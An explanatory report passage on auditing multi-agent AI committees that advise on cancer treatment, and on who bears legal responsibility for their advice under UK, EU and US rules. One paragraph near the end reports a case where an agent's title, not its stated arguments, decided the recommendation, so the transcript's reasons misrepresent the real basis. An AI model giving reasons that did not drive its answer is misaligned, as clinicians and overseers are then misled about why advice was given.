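AI committees can record how they reached a recommendation much more easily than hospital teams can. A complete log can hold the case summary, every message and vote, the prompts and the model version. Researchers transcribed only 24 of the filmed English discussions, whereas Zhu and colleagues could search thousands of complete consultations.

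A developer can also rerun a case with one member removed, which a hospital can't do because the team would remember the case. With three agents, this takes four versions of the committee, one complete and three with a member missing. Running each version five times on 100 past cases would take 2,000 consultations, or between 214 and 266 million tokens if they were as long as AI Consilium's.

The results need careful reading because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. If the complete committee gives a different answer in 10 of 100 reruns, and removing the radiologist agent changes it in 12, that agent probably contributes very little. Removing one member at a time can also understate what each contributes. If two agents notice Mrs Hale's enlarged lymph node, removing either one changes nothing, although the committee needs at least one of them. The developer should also remove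 pairs, and check whether each change made the answer better or worse.

None of this shows what happened to the patient unless the hospital links each log to the treatment given, the reason for any departure from the advice, and the later result. Survival after cancer treatment takes years to measure, but a company can replace a model within months. By then it may have withdrawn the old model, in which case nobody will be able to rerun the original committee. Faster measures, such as complications within 30 days or whether the patient refused the plan, would be less complete but available in time to be useful.

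A human team may also learn from an audit just by discussing it. An agent that starts each case afresh learns nothing from last month's mistakes unless the developer changes its prompt, documents or model. The audit therefore needs a named person with authority to make those changes or switch the system off.

### Who answers for the advice

A cancer team makes a recommendation, and the responsible clinician decides on treatment with the patient. NHS England also holds the referring clinician responsible for giving the meeting accurate information. The other members still answer for their own work, so a radiologist who misreads a scan can't shift responsibility for the mistake to the chair.

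Doctors may treat the team's agreement as protection. The review of 74 articles reports that attending meetings gives them some legal protection, and staff in the college's survey blamed defensive medicine for unnecessary discussions. A recommendation from several AI "specialists" could reassure doctors in the same way, but with less justification, because no qualified radiologist or surgeon has endorsed it.

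The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. An AI agent has no licence to lose and no money to compensate a patient, so responsibility stays with people and organisations, chiefly the clinician who accepts the advice, the hospital that installed the system and the company that made it.

Medical device rules deal mainly with the manufacturer. They depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, so a committee of seven agents is normally one product with one manufacturer. In Great Britain and the European Union, software intended to guide an individual patient's treatment is usually a medical device, and its manufacturer must show that it is safe and report serious incidents. The EU's 2017 regulation sets stricter requirements as the possible harm increases, and software whose advice could lead to a death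 can fall into the highest class. A hospital that builds its own committee from a general-purpose model may take on some of a manufacturer's duties, because the model's supplier may never have offered it for medical use.

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but only if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. An AI committee that reads a radiologist's written report might therefore qualify, but not if one of its agents reads the scan itself.

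A transcript may not show the basis for a recommendation, even if it contains pages of reasons, because the agents' arguments may not be what determined the answer. In one consultation that Zhu and colleagues examined, for example, an agent's title determined it. A doctor can check a recommendation more easily against a short list of the decisive facts, each with a link to the record, than against a long debate.

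Injured patients may also have a claim against the manufacturer. A revised EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. It may still be hard to tell a defect from poor information or careless use.

Suppose an automated summary leaves out Mrs Hale's breathing tests, the AI committee recommends surgery, and her consultant agrees after two minutes with the report. The consultant would have to answer for the decision and, under the English guidance, the referring clinician for the missing tests. The company might be liable if the summary tool was defective, and the hospital might be at fault if it gave nobody time to check the summary. Keeping the original record, the summary and the name of the person who approved the summary would help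 an investigator work out what went wrong. To prevent the mistake, the hospital would have to give that person enough time to compare the summary with the record before the committee runs.
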